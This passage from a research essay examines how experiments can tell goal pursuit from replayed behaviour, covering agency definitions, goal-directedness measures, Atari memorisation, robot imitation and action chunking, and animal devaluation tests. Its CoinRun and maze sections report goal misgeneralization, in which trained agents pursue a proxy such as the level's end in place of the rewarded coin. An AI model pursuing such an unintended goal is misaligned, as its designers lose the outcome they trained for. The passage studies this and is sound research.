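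One reply is to define the goal by what the salmon would do in other circumstances. If the stream still had water, the salmon would reach it from many starting points, so its present swimming belongs to a pattern that is plastic and persistent. This works as long as we know which other circumstances to consider. Okasha thinks such hypothetical behaviour may help, but prefers to appeal directly to an inner state that represents the end state and helps cause the process. The system compares the represented end state with its actual situation and acts on the difference. The representation need not be conscious, and it can exist even if the stream doesn't.

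Under this proposal, goal pursuit is hard to establish by observation, even when the behaviour is impressive. Portia spiders hunt by making long detours that take their prey out of sight. They appear to scan the terrain and plan a route, and they get around obstacles that would stop a marble. But according to the experiments Okasha describes, the spider chooses each direction by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision. A detour is better evidence of goal pursuit than a simple return, but it doesn't show that the spider represents the end of its route.

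Removing the charger from the track can also make a working charger-seeker look broken. One that remembers the charger's position will go to cell 10 and wait there, and one that relies on sight may wander up and down. An experimenter who scores only arrivals at the charger will count both as failures. Moving the charger elsewhere and comparing how the systems search for it would be more informative.

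### What would change the behaviour?

Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This excludes the bottle cap, which would stay where it is even if that let the water out. It also excludes the marble, which would roll downhill even if that took it away from some outcome we had in mind.

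The definition excludes even a simple feedback loop, such as a thermostat controlling a heater. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler but leaves the thermostat alone, the thermostat responds to a cold room by switching the cooler on, which makes the room colder. Marken and Powers's first model failed in much the same way when the computer reversed the handle.

A test of whether a trained system pursues an outcome can give different results depending on whether the change is made before or after training. Suppose the robot's wheels turn the wrong way, so that the command "right" moves it left. Training with the reversed wheels will produce a replayer that issues ten commands to go left. The training process and the replayer together therefore adapt to the change, and count as an agent in the sense of *Discovering Agents*. The finished replayer alone doesn't count as one, because its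 sequence is fixed. To test whether the trained system itself is pursuing an outcome, an experimenter has to make the change after training and prevent further learning, or at least say how much is allowed.

Orseau and colleagues, in *Agents and Devices*, turn the question into a contest between two kinds of description. A device description maps observations directly to actions. An agent description gives the system a goal and predicts that it will choose actions that serve it. If w is the starting probability of the agent description, and P_agent and P_device are the probabilities that each description gives to the observed behaviour, Bayes's rule gives

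P(agent | behaviour) = w·P_agent / (w·P_agent + (1 − w)·P_device).

Suppose the device description of the robot on the track is "ten steps right, then stop" and the agent description is "head for the charger". The robot can move left, move right or stay, and each description gives a probability of 0.9 to the move it predicts and 0.05 to each of the other two. During an undisturbed run, both predict every step equally well, so the odds between them don't change. If the robot takes three steps left after the forward push to cell 13, each step has a probability of 0.9 under the agent description and 0.05 under the device description, so the odds shift by a factor of 18³, or 5,832, in favour of the agent. If it takes three steps right instead, they shift by the same factor in favour of the device.

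A device description can always match the agent description's predictions by listing the right move for every situation. The track has 21 cells, so a complete list covers 441 combinations of the robot's position and the charger's, whereas "step toward the charger" is a single short rule. Because both descriptions make the same predictions, the agent description is more probable only if longer descriptions start with lower probabilities. That preference seems sensible, but it is an assumption about descriptions, and the robot's behaviour can't confirm it. For the marble, "it rolls downhill" is already short and accurate, and adding a goal would improve no prediction.

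### A score in bits

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues use pure chance as the baseline instead of a rival device. They measure how much better than chance one can predict a system's actions by assuming it optimises a utility function, a rule U that assigns a value to each outcome. Real systems make mistakes, so they allow the assumed optimiser to be imperfect. Among all policies that achieve a given average utility, they choose the one with the maximum entropy, meaning the most random one.

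For a single decision with action a in state s, this policy has the form

π_β(a | s) = exp(βU(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βU(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy picks the best action more and more reliably. The maximum entropy goal-directedness of a policy π toward U, over a run of several steps, is then

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( log₂ π_β(a_t | s_t) − log₂(1/n) ) ].

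Here n is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over the runs the policy produces. Each term is the goal hypothesis's advantage over a random guess, in bits. A system that chooses at random scores zero.

Our robot has three moves, so n = 3. For simplicity, we treat each step as a separate decision, with a value of +1 if the robot moves toward the charger, 0 if it stays put and −1 if it moves away. In an undisturbed run, the replayer and the charger-seeker both take ten steps toward the charger. With a very large β, the goal hypothesis predicts every step almost perfectly, and a perfectly predicted step adds log₂3, or about 1.585 bits. Both robots therefore score about 15.8 bits, the maximum for ten steps, although the replayer never uses the charger's location.

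After the forward push, the charger-seeker takes three steps left, again the best moves available, and still scores 15.8 bits. The replayer has taken seven steps toward the charger and now takes three away from it. The β that best fits the replayer's behaviour is 0.64. At that value, the imagined optimiser moves toward the charger 55% of the time, stays 29% and moves away 15%. Each of the seven good steps then adds 0.73 bits and each of the three bad ones subtracts 1.11, for a total of 1.8 bits.

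| Run | Replayer | Marker-follower | Charger-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, ten steps | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Pushed back three cells after step 5, thirteen steps | 9.6 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Pushed forward six cells after step 7, ten steps | 1.8 | 1.8 | 15.8 |

The backward push needs thirteen steps because the replayer's failure shows up late. Its first ten steps all go toward the charger, so scoring only those would give a perfect 15.8, even though the robot is about to stop at cell 7.

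The score is also an average, so rare disturbances barely affect it. If the forward push happens in only one run out of a hundred, the replayer scores 15.3 and the charger-seeker 15.8, so a score computed from ordinary operation would barely distinguish them. The formula only summarises behaviour under the disturbances tested, and someone still has to choose those disturbances.

Another limitation is that the score is always relative to a particular utility function. If U counts steps to the right, the replayer gets the full 15.8 bits after the forward push and the charger-seeker gets 1.8, so the replayer counts as highly "goal-directed" toward moving right ten times. This is the old worry about treating "make the moves in this table" as a goal. We can use the measure to find which of several candidate outcomes best predicts the behaviour, but the experimenter has to decide which candidates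 count as goals.

### Is there one fact to find?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their objections to the maximum entropy measure itself involves a mouse walking around a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good at getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as optimal pursuit. The definition therefore seems to make any agent goal-directed toward anything it can't influence.

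If U is the same whatever the mouse does, π_β is uniform for every β, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this, but reply that zero is also the highest score available in that maze, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. I don't find this convincing, since zero bits means that the goal hypothesis predicts nothing. But a mouse that methodically searches every corridor also scores zero, which is a gap in the measure caused, again, by the missing goal-object. To give the mouse credit for searching, one has to average over mazes that sometimes contain cheese.

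In a harder case, two mice compete for the same piece of cheese. If one moves away from it, the other needs to know whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's best move depends on what the other does. The causal models behind the measure describe one agent in surroundings that don't respond strategically. Game theory can handle the mutual dependence, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit for agents that work among people and other agents, but it doesn't affect experiments on a single system in a controlled setting. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful there if researchers state their assumptions.

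*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument. It starts from four conditions for agency: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate within the system, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to what happens. The observer has to make a choice to apply each condition, and together these choices form a frame of reference.

Whether an action originates within a system depends on the variables in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own method. For example, the boundary of a person using a stick may or may not include the stick. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° can be said to have the goal of outputting 20°, and a rock the goal of rolling downhill. A policy that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if adaptation means any change in output, but not if it means a change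 in the policy itself.

Whether a system counts as pursuing an end state can depend solely on what the observer includes in the system. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) considers Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass to the left but not to the right, so the gas always ends up in the left chamber, however it started. An observer who counts only the gas as the system sees many starting states lead to one end state, so the gas appears to have the goal of shrinking. If the system also includes the demon and its memory, the starting states no longer converge, because the memory still records where the molecules came from.

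Another reason for suspicion is that, as Okasha points out, people readily see purposes where there are none. Okasha adds that the processes biologists call goal-directed may have little else in common. For example, an explanation of how a salmon finds its stream doesn't help explain how a tadpole becomes a frog.

I think the best answer to these doubts is to accept that the question needs a frame and to specify one. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two observers who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. On the track, suppose we draw the boundary around the controller, take reaching the charger as the candidate outcome, and use the forward push as the test. Whether the robot turns round is then a matter of fact, and the replayer will stop at cell 16 however we describe it.

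Some frames also give better predictions than others. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle for choosing between them, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. For example, if Samengo's demon stops working on weekends, an observer who attributes the shrinking to the gas will make wrong predictions for those days, and so has a reason to redraw the boundary. A drawback of this answer is that it no longer treats goal pursuit as a property that a system has regardless of the question being asked. But an experiment could only support a claim about a particular outcome under particular disturbances.

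### What behaviour can't settle

Even within a fixed frame, behaviour may fit several goals. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a system's rewards from its actions, but a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes no action better than any other. Researchers usually exclude such solutions by adding a principle, such as a preference for simple rewards or the maximum entropy assumption above. The goal they infer then depends on that principle as well as on the data.

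Bellot, Richens and Everitt, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), study a more favourable case by assuming that a world model, an internal picture of how actions lead to consequences, guides the agent's behaviour. They prove bounds on what observers can infer about the agent's beliefs from its actions, and on how well these inferences predict what it will do in an environment where nobody has observed it. Several world models can fit everything the observer has seen and still lead to different actions in a new environment, so behavioural data alone may only narrow down the possibilities.

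Two more robots on the track show how this can happen. One has the goal of reaching the marker and has its correct location. The other has the goal of reaching the charger, but has a false belief that the charger is always at the marker. Both walk to cell 10, return there after either push, and still go there when the experimenter moves the charger to cell 4. The four tests therefore can't distinguish the first robot's different goal from the second robot's false belief.

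These limits apply only to a given set of observations, and an experimenter can collect more. Showing the robots that the charger is at cell 4 should change where the second robot goes but not where the first goes. If both ignore the demonstration, the ambiguity remains, because the second robot may be unable to revise its belief. If the robots are controlled by neural networks, the experimenter can also try to find the stored position of the charger and overwrite it, which would redirect the second robot and have no effect on the first.

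## Do reinforcement learning agents correct course or replay memorised actions?

Reinforcement learning agents can correct course or replay memorised actions, and a high score is not enough to tell which they are doing. The clearest case of replay comes from old video games, where a program that ignored the screen could outscore agents that learned to play by using it.

### The Brute and sticky actions

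The Arcade Learning Environment is a platform on which AI agents play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The console had no source of randomness, so almost every game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick actions always has the same result. An agent can score well by memorising one good sequence, like the replayer on the track.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe the Brute, a program built to exploit games in which the same actions always produce the same result. It stores every history of actions and screens as a branching tree, and one visit to a branch is enough to establish its exact score. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best path so far, then follows it again, occasionally inserting a random action to search for a better path. The stored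 screens add no information, since the actions determine them. In an earlier comparison, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Blind search needs a lot of computation when the action sequence is long. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes a similar program for Frogger that tried all five available actions at every frame. Getting the score to 9 took at least 1,320 further simulation steps and 23 minutes, and the search for a score of 10 ran out of memory.

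Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to distinguish memorised sequences from policies that respond to the game. At each step, with probability ς, the game repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one. They set ς to 0.25, so a new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, and the average delay is a third of a step. This delay matters little to a player who can see the screen, but a sequence of ten actions, each different from the one before, has only a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of being executed entirely on time.

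They compared the Brute with the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that uses recent screens to estimate how much each action will add to the score. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games after 50 million frames of play.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
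| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell to 4% of its deterministic level on Asterix and 10% on Space Invaders, while DQN scored 89% and 102% of its deterministic level. A simpler learning method with hand-designed features lost about a fifth of its score on both games.

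The agents also trained with sticky actions, so the results don't show how a DQN trained in the deterministic game would have coped. The Brute probably collapsed partly because it failed to learn. Random repeats make the same actions lead to different histories, so the program rarely returns to a branch whose value it has stored. Machado and colleagues also reproduce results by Hausknecht and Stone, who compared two versions of another game-playing agent. The version that had memorised its actions did much worse under mild randomness. The version trained with randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but was more robust.

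Sticky actions also disturb a repetitive sequence fairly little. On the track, the replayer gives the same command ten times, so stickiness matters only at the start, when the robot may stay at rest for a step or more, and at the end, when it may keep moving after the command to stop. These errors sometimes cancel, and the replayer still stops at cell 10 in 60% of runs. The marker-follower stops there in 75% of runs. In the rest, an extra step takes it past the marker and it continues to the end of the track. The charger-seeker always steps back if it overshoots.

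Researchers had already tried to discourage memorisation by starting each test game with a random number of idle steps. This defeats a single fixed sequence, but the game is still deterministic after the delay. With at most k idle steps there are only k + 1 possible openings, so a program can memorise a sequence for each and use the first few screens to select the right one. According to Machado and colleagues, programs like the Brute still perform well under this protocol and when games start from positions sampled from human play. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect.

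Sticky actions began as a test for memorisation and have since become a routine setting. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses them when comparing learning algorithms on 57 Atari games, and mentions that most research with sticky actions still restricts agents to the joystick actions that matter in each game, which should make the task easier. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for learning in random environments, classes them as a type of randomness that affects only what the agent's own actions can influence. A good score with sticky actions is evidence that a policy uses its observations, but it doesn't establish which outcome the policy is pursuing. For example, agents trained on the platform game CoinRun can get past obstacles and still ignore a coin that has moved.

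### Walking without sensors

Memorisation worked in Atari games because nothing unexpected could happen. Walking seems to need feedback more, since a body on legs can trip or tip over. But Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, got simulated bodies to walk, hop and swim using oscillators that receive no sensor readings. The desired position of joint i at time t is

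q_i(t) = a_i · sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i.

Here a_i is the size of the swing, b_i its midpoint and φ_i its timing relative to the other joints. The angle θ_i advances at one speed during half of each cycle and at another during the other half. Time is the only input, so a computer can calculate the whole sequence of desired positions before the body moves. An optimisation program tuned about a dozen of these numbers by trial and error.

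Across five tasks, the oscillators performed about as well as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm whose policies had about 800 times as many parameters. They scored higher than PPO on a four-legged body (1,235 against 796) and lower on a one-legged hopper (1,241 against 1,817). Soft actor-critic (SAC), the strongest learning algorithm in the comparison, beat the oscillators on most tasks and scored 4,514 on the four-legged body.

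Raffin and colleagues then disturbed the trained controllers. When one sensor gave only zeros or got stuck at a large value, the learned policies performed worse, but the oscillators did not. Random pushes of 5 newtons, about 50 per episode, did reduce the oscillators' performance. A fixed rhythm can't respond to a push or get a fallen robot back on its feet.

When SAC trained with noise on the affected sensor, it learned to ignore that sensor and largely kept its performance, so the reading was probably not essential for walking. The ordinary SAC policy was using feedback, but it had come to depend partly on a reading it didn't need, which made it more fragile.

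The difference was larger on a real robot, a cat-sized quadruped with springs in its joints. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot, while the oscillators' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in a simulator without realistic motors. The result shows that a controller can reach an outcome without using feedback about it, and that a feedback policy can fail badly when its surroundings change. It doesn't show the best that learned feedback can do, because Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the randomised training that engineers often use to prepare a policy for real hardware.

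Whether the walking is open loop depends on whether the joint controllers count as part of the system or part of the environment. Raffin and colleagues count them as part of the environment. Each is a simple feedback controller that compares the joint's desired position with its actual one and turns the difference into a torque. Each joint therefore corrects its own angle, but the oscillators receive no information about the robot's balance or progress.

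### Why a policy that uses observations may not recover

SAC learns by trial and error, so it visits many bad states during training. Many robot policies learn by imitation instead. In behavioural cloning, a network trains on recorded demonstrations to output the action the demonstrator took after each observation. Good demonstrators rarely go off course, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back.

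If every demonstration on the track runs from cell 0 to cell 10, the recordings fit the marker-follower and the charger-seeker equally well. So a cloned policy's behaviour after a push to cell 13 depends on how the network happens to generalise.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much damage this can do. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the policy departs from the expert's action, measured in the states that the expert visits. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) the expert's, then

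J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

For a task of 100 steps (T) and an error rate of one in a thousand (ε), T²ε is 10. If each mistake lost a single step and had no further consequences, the expected loss would be Tε, or 0.1 steps.

The square in the bound comes from the case where all the mistakes are put at the start. An average error ε of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step and no chance of one later. If the policy never recovers from that mistake, it incurs the maximum loss on all 100 steps, so the expected loss is 10% of 100, or 10. Its later errors don't count towards ε because they happen in states that the expert never visits. If the chance of a first mistake is instead 0.001 at every step, the expected loss is about 5. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound from 10 to 40.

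These worst cases assume that the policy doesn't recover. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a way to teach recovery, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned policy runs, the expert labels the states the policy reaches with the right actions, and the policy trains again on all the data collected so far. If a policy has error rate ε in the states it visits, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert then takes over. If the expert could always limit that to three steps' worth of loss, the bound in the example would be 0.3 instead of 10.

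When a cloned policy meets an unfamiliar state, it may retrieve a familiar movement. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a robot arm to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. They used a diffusion policy, which generates a sequence of actions by starting from random numbers and removing the noise step by step. When they put the cup between the training positions, the policy almost exactly reproduced the movement for one of the neighbouring positions. A policy that had learned to generalise would have produced an intermediate movement. When they replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still produced a movement from its training data, though not always the right one.

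He and colleagues also built a lookup table that finds the most similar training observation and plays back the recorded actions. When the cup was in a familiar position, both the table and the diffusion policy succeeded every time. This kind of policy responds to the cup's position, but it does so by replaying a stored sequence of actions. The experiments used small datasets, and He and colleagues think policies trained on much larger ones may begin to generalise.

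### Action chunking

Modern robot policies are often designed to act for short periods without new observations. In action chunking, a policy predicts a sequence of actions (a chunk) from the latest observation, and the robot executes some or all of them open loop before the policy predicts again. Each open-loop stretch may last half a second to a second.

How long an agent can safely execute a fixed sequence of actions depends on how predictable its surroundings are. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) analyses a world that departs from a fixed rule with probability ε at each step. The chance that nothing unexpected happens before the last of h actions is (1 − ε)^(h−1). With ε = 0.01, that is 93% for a chunk of 8 actions and 37% for a chunk of 100.

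Chunking usually improves cloned policies, even though it gives up feedback. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that chunking raised average success on 90 simulated tasks from 68.9% to 89.2%. On Tool Hang, a task that requires precise insertion, success rose from 28.0% to 75.2%.

Lazzati and colleagues tested the common explanation that chunking helps by leaving fewer decisions at which errors can compound. They used delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. These policies make as many decisions as an ordinary single-step policy, yet they reached 94.0% on the 90 tasks, better than chunking. Their advantage apparently comes from using older observations, which contain less of the policy's own accumulated error and so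 look more like the demonstrations. In the researchers' worst-case analysis of a task with H steps, the performance loss of a single-step policy can grow in proportion to 2^H. With chunks or delays of k steps, it grows at most in proportion to (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 20 and k = 10, these factors are about a million and 121.

A cloned policy may have no good rule for the states its errors lead to, so reacting promptly to those states can make things worse. That may be why old information helps the policy, even though delay made the heater's temperature swing wildly. The heater had a good rule for correcting errors but applied it too late.

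Delay doesn't fully explain the benefit of chunking. On Tool Hang, the delayed policy succeeded only 51.6% of the time. When Lazzati and colleagues chose the delay at random at each step, success rose to 71.8%, close to the chunked policy's rate. They conclude that a chunked policy also benefits from combining predictions based on observations of different ages, much as a group of models often predicts better than one.

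Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, give more weight to the demonstrators' memory. A person may pause before gripping an object, and a policy that receives only the last two camera frames can't determine how long the pause has lasted. If it chooses a new action at every step, it may hover over a table leg indefinitely, repeating movements that are each plausible on their own, whereas executing a chunk of actions commits it to finishing.

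The researchers tested this with a scripted demonstrator whose actions depended only on information the policy could also observe. Policies trained on its demonstrations did best, or nearly so, when they used a new observation at every step. When the researchers added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script, chunking helped again. They also gave policies more frames of context and tested them on two physical tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag.

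| Frames in context | Actions per observation | One pill | Paper in bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between 90% and 75% could be due to chance. But the same pattern appeared in four simulated tasks, where policies with enough context did best, or nearly best, when they reacted most often.

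The two accounts conflict in places. Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much a task's demonstrators relied on the past and how much chunking helped, and they say that policies with long histories usually perform very poorly. The amount of training data may explain much of the disagreement. Lazzati and colleagues' main benchmark has 50 demonstrations per task, whereas Zeng and colleagues mostly used at least 200. When they used only 100, executing four actions at a time worked best even with the demonstrator that had no hidden memory. Compounding error therefore seems to matter most when data are scarce.

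Chunking clearly hurts performance when the surroundings change mid-chunk. In *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026), robots had to align blocks with moving goal zones, and policies that executed eight actions per observation did significantly worse than their single-step versions. In separate tasks with random disturbances added to the robot's actions, an eight-action policy had the worst average result of the methods compared.

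### Does replanning shrink an error?

A single-step policy can react sooner than one that executes chunks of actions, but its reaction may not be a correction. A chunked policy can also be stable without correcting errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks keep a learned policy stable if the open-loop dynamics are stable, which roughly means that small deviations die away without any correction.

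Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured what happens to small deviations in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. The method resembles the calculation of the share cancelled for the heater. Goyal added a small error to one action and replayed the remaining actions unchanged. In ten of the tasks, Goyal also let a trained policy choose a new action at every step after the error. In each case, Goyal tracked the distance between the disturbed run and an undisturbed one over 24 steps, and fitted a rate λ at which it grew or shrank:

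log(distance after j steps) ≈ α + λj.

The constant α reflects the size of the initial error. A state counted as unstable if the error grew fast enough to double within the 24 steps, and as stable if it shrank fast enough to halve in that time, provided the rate was statistically clear.

During replay, no more than about 5% of states in any task were stable. Between 3% and 31% were unstable, and the rest were neither. Replanning often stopped an error from growing but rarely shrank it, and there were almost no states where replay amplified an error and replanning clearly reduced it. The unstable share depends heavily on the period measured. On a simple lifting task it was 21% over 24 steps but 70% over the first 8, because errors grew mostly early on and then levelled off.

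This suggests that standard imitation training doesn't reliably teach a policy to undo its errors, even when it gets a new observation at every step. Goyal recommends training policies on disturbed states, and Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues propose adding noise to some demonstrations so that the recordings include the expert's corrections.

However, λ measures whether a system returns to its old path, and a system can pursue an outcome without doing that. After the backward push, the charger-seeker stays three cells behind its undisturbed run until that run reaches the charger, then catches up in the last three steps. Over the first five steps after the push, λ would be zero, so Goyal's method would detect no correction even though the robot is heading straight for the charger.

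## Does the behaviour change when the outcome is moved or loses its value?

Trained systems often keep going to the place where an outcome used to be, and some keep working for an outcome that has become worthless. A push can't reveal either fault, because it changes neither the outcome's location nor its value. Moving the charger on the track shows whether the robot is pursuing the charger or only going to its old location. Cutting the charger's power tests whether the robot's behaviour depends on the charger's value.

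### A coin that moves

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, gets past monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin at random places in the test levels, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

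Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in new situations but scores badly because it appears to pursue something other than what training rewarded. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible.

The problem is hard to see from the success rate alone, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved right, with or without jumping, got it in 55.50%. They think the small difference comes from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it. The paper promotes a company's method for correcting the fault, but this comparison doesn't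 depend on that method.

The coin may still have had a slight influence. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline and found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy would if it could not detect the coin.

When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin much less often in the test levels, and a larger share reduced the misses further. An agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2% of the available reward in training, so even a small penalty for ignoring the coin was enough to change what the agents learned.

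### The right-hand end, or just rightwards?

An agent that runs to the end of the level could be heading for the wall, trying to get as far right as possible, or moving right whatever happens. Langosco and colleagues tested the first possibility by making the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back after passing through. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

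Like the forward push on the track, the test lets the agent overshoot, and the agent behaved like the marker-follower. The test also exposed a conflict within the network between the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's prediction was highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to it. Anyone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

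The permeable wall doesn't distinguish an agent that tries to get as far right as possible from one that just moves right. A level with a dead end would, if the only way further right began with a detour to the left. The first agent should turn back and take the detour, while the second should stay in the dead end. The experimenter would first have to check that the agent can travel left at all, because CoinRun gives it little practice at doing so.

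Langosco and colleagues also formally define goal misgeneralization, using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agent and device descriptions. A policy qualifies if its reward is low and, on average, an agent description predicts its behaviour better than a device description does. They tested the comparison on paths they had constructed by rule in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave paths that led reliably to the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route a probability of 0.0674.

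This check is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the device descriptions could use only the type of cell in front of the robot and so could not store a move for each position. The calculation also did not cover the CoinRun agents, because it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. We therefore don't know whether those agents pursue a goal in this report's sense, even though their failure is the standard example of goal misgeneralization.

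### A corner, a colour or a shape

The evidence for goal pursuit is stronger in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent on mazes with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Each maze requires a different route, so the agent couldn't have got there by moving in a constant direction or repeating a fixed sequence of moves. But we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the network represents the corner as a destination.

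A further experiment varied the position of the cheese in training, within a region near the corner. As the region grew, the agent did better in mazes with cheese anywhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was enough to help. Rare exceptions that place the outcome far away may teach more than frequent small shifts, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

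In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in the maze. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so colour usually mattered more than shape. Nothing in training had established which of the two the agent should follow. The same trajectories would be misgeneralization if the designer wanted lines, but correct behaviour if the designer wanted yellow things.

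### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have a test that changes an outcome's value without moving it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them another type that didn't depend on pressing. They then taught some rats an aversion to the food that the lever produced, and the rest an aversion to the other food. They created the aversion by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

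When the rats next had access to the lever, those with an aversion to its food pressed less. Both groups had been ill and had learned aversions of similar strength, so illness in general can't explain the difference. The rats must have retained some information about which food the lever produced. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation, and call a response goal-directed if it declines and a habit if it continues.

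The rats are tested without food because, if pressing still produced pellets, they could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty, and even a pure habit would weaken. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as other rats while no pellets came, and pressed less only after the pellets returned, so a test with pellets would have missed the habit. Withholding food also reduces pressing, but it does so in both groups, so they can still be compared.

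de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain that a change in value can affect an action directly only under two conditions. The animal has to know that the action produces the outcome, and it has to be able to evaluate the outcome in light of its present needs. A rat can therefore fail the test because it lacks either one, without having an especially strong habit.

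A rat can also fail the test because it hasn't yet learned that the reward has lost its value. In several earlier experiments, Balleine and Dickinson found that one bout of illness after sucrose reduced lever pressing only if the rats tasted the sucrose again before the test. Robert Rescorla found a reduction without this second taste. Balleine and colleagues suggest that whether rats need the second taste depends on how close the action is to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Half the rats received an injection that made them ill immediately afterwards, and half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose.

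In the unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the other rats, but the first action just as much. In a further experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action too. An outcome's loss of value can therefore change the same rat's behaviour at one step of a sequence but not at another.

### Making the action pointless

Contingency degradation leaves the outcome's value alone and removes the action's effect on it. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure of that effect,

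ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

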